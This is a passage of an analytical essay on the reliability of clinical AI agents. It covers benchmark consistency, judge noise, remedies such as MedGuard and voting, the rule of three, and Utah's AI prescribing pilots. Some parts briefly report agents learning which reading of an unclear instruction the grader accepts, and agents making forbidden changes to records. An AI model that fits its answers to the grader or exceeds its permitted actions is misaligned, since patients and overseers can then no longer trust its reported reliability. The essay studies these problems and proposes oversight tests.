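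GPT-5.5's results vary more between runs than the judge's noise would produce. On tasks that the agent always did correctly, this noise would give two runs different verdicts 17% of the time. If GPT-5.5 did about half of the tasks correctly every time, noise would produce different verdicts on about 9% of pairs of runs, but the observed figure is 23%. On these assumptions, the judge's noise accounts for up to two-fifths of the inconsistency, and the rest comes from the agent. This estimate could be off by a good deal because it takes its noise level from another benchmark's judge.

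χ-Bench grades by the majority of several votes, which removes most random grading error, yet its agents' results still varied from run to run. Regrading with the GLM judge instead of the Claude judge changed the scores more than it changed this variation. Tasks that Opus 4.6 passed every time accounted for 67% of its successes under both judges. That share rose from 64% to 65% for GLM-5.1 and fell from 45% to 38% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5's single-run score did not change.

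### High scores from forty words

High scores also have a weakness, which Buckley and colleagues found by withholding parts of each case from GPT-5. They gave it the opening, asked for an answer, then repeated this with slightly longer openings. Their trained judge scored every answer with the rubrics from earlier studies. The main set was 50 *New England Journal* cases, whose full presentations are usually about 1,080 words long.

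With 50 tokens or fewer, about 40 words, GPT-5's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right one in 42% of the cases. GPT-5 needed even less for questions about managing a patient, earning at least 80% of the available points within 50 tokens on four of five such questions and within ten tokens on three of them. It also reached 80% on all four cases with the 19-point rubric.

A model can score well without any test results by matching a patient's age, sex and main complaint to a typical disease. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the wording of the management questions also gave away key details. In either case, a high score under these rubrics doesn't show that the model used the rest of the chart, or that it would revise its answer when a later result pointed to a different one.

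GPT-5 is unlikely to have remembered the cases, because the journal cases appeared after its training data ended and the others had never been on the internet. A stronger objection is that the judge may have been too lenient, and the researchers concede that one of the four journal cases they print is borderline. In the other three, GPT-5 listed the exact diagnosis among its top three.

GPT-5 is also an old model by now, but its age matters less than usual for this experiment because the result is mainly about the test. A stronger model would presumably guess better from the same forty words, making the score even less informative about how it reads a chart. Age does matter for whether models revise a first impression, which the experiment did not measure and which newer models may do better.

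Doctors also form a first impression from a sentence or two, but nobody gave physicians the same forty words, so GPT-5's 42% can't be compared with a human score. Comparing scoring rules is more useful. GPT-5's share fell from 42% to 14% when only the top three diagnoses counted, and to 12% when only the first counted.

Strict scoring also lowers results on complete cases. *InclusionMed* adapts 312 cases from the same journal's series of hospital case records. An answer counts only if the main diagnosis is right and the case supports every additional diagnosis the model names. GPT-6 Astra's published averages imply a score of about 54%. Microsoft's panel of o3 models reached 85.5% on cases from the journal, with a judge that also accepted near matches. The cases and models differ, so the scoring can't account for the whole gap, but rejecting answers with unsupported extra diagnoses makes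 the task harder.

Current models are also relatively weak at noticing missing information. On HealthBench Professional, which has eight categories, seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on items about gathering or clarifying information. A test that supplies the whole case in one paragraph doesn't measure this skill.

### Conclusions that hold up

The finding about orders is the most reliable because PhysicianBench checks orders with software, so the results depend little on the judge's opinion. In a single run, the ten leading models failed between 11% and 27% of the action checkpoints. Some physicians would forget orders too, but the patient would still go without the test or drug.

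The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time also holds, since it persisted under a second judge and under majority voting. Its exact size is less certain, because part of GPT-5.5's drop from 46% to 28% on PhysicianBench may be due to the grader.

Close rankings do not hold up when the judge or benchmark changes. Switching judges erased most of Opus 4.6's lead on χ-Bench, and GPT-6 Astra ranked at the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of another.

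Comparisons with physicians apply only to the tasks the physicians were given. OpenAI's comparison covers written replies, and the emergency chart study covers diagnoses. Neither covers a whole consultation, including placing orders and writing the note.

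## What makes clinical agents more consistent, and how much proof would less supervision need?

A model's consistency can depend on the software around it. Developers have given agents better tools, made them follow written guidelines one question at a time, and built software that recovers from errors in the record system. A hospital could also run an agent several times and take a vote. Each remedy removes some failures, but a hospital that wants to supervise less needs to know how many remain, which takes more test cases than most clinical benchmarks contain.

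### Better tools and clearer instructions

In the original MedAgentBench, the agent had to write out every server request. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave it a separate tool for each kind of search or order, a calculator, and a tool that puts the final answer in the required format. New instructions told the agent to plan first, restate any conditions in the task, and act only when those conditions were met. With GPT-4.1, this agent completed 91% of the 300 tasks. The best score in the original test was 70%, but it came from a different model, so the improvement can't be credited to the new tools and instructions alone.

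The researchers then added a memory. After a failed task, a language model read the task, the agent's answer and the grader's result, and wrote one to three sentences of advice that stayed in the agent's instructions. In one type of task, the agent is asked to order a new hemoglobin A1C test if the last result is more than a year old. The instruction does not cover patients who have never had the test, and the agent ordered one for only some of them. After the memory included advice to treat a missing result as an old one, the agent passed every task of this type. With the same advice, it also stopped ordering follow-up potassium tests for patients with normal potassium, a mistake it had been making on a different type of task.

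Memory raised the overall score to 98%, but that figure probably overstates the agent's reliability. The published percentages match counts out of all 300 tasks (98% is 294), so they seem to include the failed tasks that the memories came from. The agent also learned which interpretation of an unclear instruction this grader accepts, when a hospital might prefer that it ask for clarification.

The agent completed 266 of 300 new tasks (88.7%), which a physician chose from a language model's drafts. In one task it failed, it was supposed to stop all drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It canceled one order for the nausea drug ondansetron but missed a second that appeared in the record only as free text. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues say clinical use requires accuracy above 95%.

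All of these scores come from single attempts, so it is unknown whether the agent would pass the same 266 tasks again. The new tools should at least remove one source of variation. Some of the differing orders in *Same Patient, Different Order* were requests the agent had sent to the wrong address on the server, and with a dedicated referral tool the agent doesn't have to supply an address.

Tools and reference material can also make answers more complete. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent* tested GPT-4 on 20 cancer cases whose treatment plans should have contained 109 points in total. GPT-4 covered 30% of the points alone and 87% with medical tools and a document search. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably score much higher without tools.

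### Following a written guideline one question at a time

When a patient phones a triage service, a nurse picks the guideline for the main complaint and works down its questions, starting with those where a "yes" would mean calling an ambulance. The first "yes" decides how urgently the patient needs care. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 follows the same procedure. The model picks one of 314 guidelines and answers each question true or false from the notes of the call. A fixed rule, not the model, then sets the urgency from the first true answer.

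The researchers ran this system and three simpler ones ten times each on 50 scenarios. They counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right one of five urgency bands.

| Method | Average accuracy | Right on all 10 runs | Mixed results | Wrong on all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline, question by question | 96.6% | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Guideline text in the prompt | 91.8% | 43 | 6 | 1 |
| Web search | 70.6% | 28 | 13 | 9 |
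| GPT-5.2 alone | 65.8% | 28 | 10 | 12 |

GPT-5.2 alone gave the same answer on all ten runs in 40 of the 50 scenarios, but 12 of those 40 answers were wrong. In most of its errors, the model recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. It was already fairly consistent without the guideline, which mainly corrected its repeated mistakes.

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. When the researchers pasted the guideline into the prompt and let the model choose the urgency, the number of scenarios it always got right rose from 28 to 43. Answering question by question added four more, which could be chance. The full set of 566 scenarios gives firmer evidence, although from single runs. When the model had to choose the exact recommendation for these, its accuracy was 47% alone, 90% with the guideline in the prompt and 95% with the questions answered one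 by one. The researchers removed the questions together with a rule that sends some patients on to a more suitable guideline, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The publisher of the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, each to test a particular question in a guideline, which favors a system built on those guidelines. Five triage nurses got 94.4% of the 50 scenarios right. On short cases from two earlier studies, the system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail the guidelines need, so a nurse would have had to ask the caller another question. The system cannot ask questions, and it treats anything the notes leave out as absent.

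This remedy requires written rules that settle the decision. Such rules exist for phone triage and much insurance review, but primary care physicians sent PhysicianBench's consultations to specialists because they had no simple rule to apply.

### Recovering from errors in the record system

Benchmarks usually give an agent working software. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into 255 MedAgentBench tasks. A search might fail briefly, return old or incomplete results, or return another patient's data.

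An order that times out is especially hard to handle because the error message is the same whether or not the server saved the order. Retrying may order the drug twice, and not retrying may leave the patient without it. MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and the record, compares the record before and after the attempt and repeats the order only if no matching entry has appeared. It also checks that search results belong to the right patient and are current and complete.

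The researchers tested nine configurations of small open models. On tasks that a model could complete when there were no faults, it failed 32% to 68% of the runs with a fault. MedGuard raised success on these tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B completed 88% of all tasks when there were no faults, 45% when there were faults, and 89% when there were faults and it used MedGuard.

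In 60 of the runs, the server saved the order and then reported a timeout. Qwen3-8B placed 51 duplicate orders with software that retried every failed request, five on its own, and none with MedGuard.

Written advice on how to recover helped much less than MedGuard did. In runs with faults, GPT-OSS-20B completed 70% on its own, 69% with written advice and 92% with MedGuard. For three of the four models in this part of the study, removing MedGuard's checks on search results lowered completion by 7 to 16 points, and removing its check on orders lowered it by 5 to 7.

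MedGuard did not make every model safer. Among 202 runs that required an order or other entry, the number in which the agent made a forbidden change to the record fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. MedGuard also failed in all 60 runs for each of four models when the server saved an order but did not show it right away, as can happen in a busy system. These faults were artificial, so the results don't show how often they occur in a hospital. Frontier models may also recover better without help.

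### Voting over repeated runs

Suppose an agent completes a given case with probability p each time. The chance that at least two of three runs succeed is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a case correctly on each run, a majority of three independent runs will be correct 97% of the time. If the chance is 50% per run, it stays at 50% with voting, and if it is 20%, it falls to 10%. Voting therefore makes an agent better at cases it usually gets right and worse at cases it usually gets wrong.

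Taking a majority vote over three runs can add only a few completed tasks. In the reconstructed PhysicianBench counts for GPT-5.5, at least two of three runs passed on 49 of 100 tasks (28 passed every time and 21 passed twice), compared with an average of 46.3 for a single run. Voting adds a third of an expected success on each of the 21 tasks passed twice (7 in all) and loses a third on each of the 13 passed once (4.3 in all). It makes no difference on the 66 tasks where all three runs had the same result. The hospital would pay for about 126 tool calls per patient instead of 42 to complete 2.7 more tasks per hundred.

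The triage results have the same limit. GPT-5.2 alone was wrong on all ten runs in 12 of the 50 scenarios, so no vote among those runs could have produced the right answer.

Even the gain of 2.7 tasks assumes that the software could identify two plans as both correct. A vote counts identical answers, which is easy for a triage level or a yes-or-no verdict. But two good plans for the adrenal patient could differ slightly in dose and in how they word the follow-up, so three runs may produce three different texts with no majority.

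Software could instead take a majority vote on each order, because the record stores orders in a fixed format. If an agent randomly omits a cardiology referral in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will omit it only about 10% of the time. However, voting could combine parts of different plans, such as one drug and the monitoring schedule for another. It also can't add an order that the agent omits every time.

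A checker that always recognized a correct plan would do much better than a vote. With three runs to choose from, it would find a correct plan for all 62 tasks that GPT-5.5 passed at least once, but a physician would have to do most of the checking.

### The rule of three

None of these remedies gets failures to zero, so how many clean cases would justify less supervision? If an agent fails a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

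p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n cases with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

| Independent cases | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Even a perfect score on all 100 PhysicianBench tasks would be compatible with an agent that fails three patients in every hundred.

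The cases must all be different. If an agent completes ten cases 50 times each, its 500 successes are weak evidence about how it will do on the next patient. The runs cover only ten independent cases, so the agent could still fail up to about a quarter of new ones. (The rule gives 30%, but it is rough for so few cases.) The 50 runs of each case do show that the agent probably fails that case less than 6% of the time.

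Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. The correlation between two runs of the same task is

ρ = (share of pairs in which both pass − p²) / (p(1 − p))

On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 passed both runs of a pair 35% of the time and its pass rate p is 0.463, so ρ, the correlation between runs of the same consultation, is about 0.54. Its 300 runs therefore estimate its average score about as precisely as 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.54), or 144, different consultations run once each.

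### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app takes images of the patient's face and asks about medical history. It treats only mild to moderate acne with topical drugs, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The state's twelve-month agreement with the company includes a statement that it is not an endorsement (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

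ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

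If none of the first 100 patients had a serious event, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 3%. But physicians approved those prescriptions first, so this result would apply to the AI and two physicians together. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 will have received a prescription straight from the AI. Even if none of those 400 had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or one patient in 133, which would be far too high for an acne cream. The case for the pilot's safety therefore rests mainly on what doctors already know about these drugs, and the company itself calls acne treatment low risk and well understood.

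The agreement target is also loose. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. Physicians also see the AI's prescription before they judge it, so they may accept a reasonable suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

Sampling 10% of cases will find common errors but can miss rarer ones. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a physician who checked 100 at random would see none of the wrong ones in about 35% of months.

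Acne is a much narrower task than a PhysicianBench consultation, which could come from any of 21 specialties. An agent might be excellent at thyroid disease and poor at kidney disease. If it completed 500 cases without a failure, spread evenly across all 21 specialties, there would be only about 24 cases in each, enough to show that the failure rate in any one specialty is below roughly 12%.

Utah's older pilot, which began in January 2026, deals with part of this problem by counting reviews separately for each group of medicines. The company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group before the renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, enough for at most one group to complete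 all 1,250 reviews, so collecting this much evidence is slow even for a simple task.

The AI completed fewer than 600 of those requests. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If the AI completed all 13, they make up at least 2% of the renewals it completed. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the board wanted the pilot stopped.

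A November review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026), found that most of the evidence came from technical tests, prototypes and conceptual papers, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. That makes Doctronic's figures useful, even though they come from the company and cover only renewals.

### What a reviewing clinician can and cannot catch

Until there is more evidence, the usual safeguard is to have a clinician approve the agent's work. A physician who reads the adrenal patient's plan has a good chance of noticing fludrocortisone, because the drug is listed there and doesn't suit the patient's condition. The missing cardiology referral is much harder to notice, and *Same Patient, Different Order* describes an omission like this as a silent failure, because the run's log contains no sign of it. A hospital should therefore use software to check for missing orders,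 so that physicians can focus on clinical judgement.

Reviewers also can't account for information they don't have. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that the system has access to a patient's lab results or doctor's notes. A physician who reviews only the information the AI had could approve a renewal that the latest blood test would have ruled out.

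Reviewers can also start approving everything automatically. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that the agent is then working with less supervision than its rules state. They propose measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They would also insert proposals with serious errors, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. The paper is a working draft about banks and contains no results, but a hospital could run the same test with plans that lack a referral or name the wrong dose.

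The rule of three applies to reviewers too. A physician who catches all 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of errors. If an agent makes a harmful error in one case in ten and the physician misses 10% of those errors, 1% of patients are exposed to one. The true figure could be higher, because real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

This evidence also goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues would require new tests after a change to the model, its tools or its permissions. Companies now replace their leading models every few months, but Doctronic took nine months to collect 2,317 requests.
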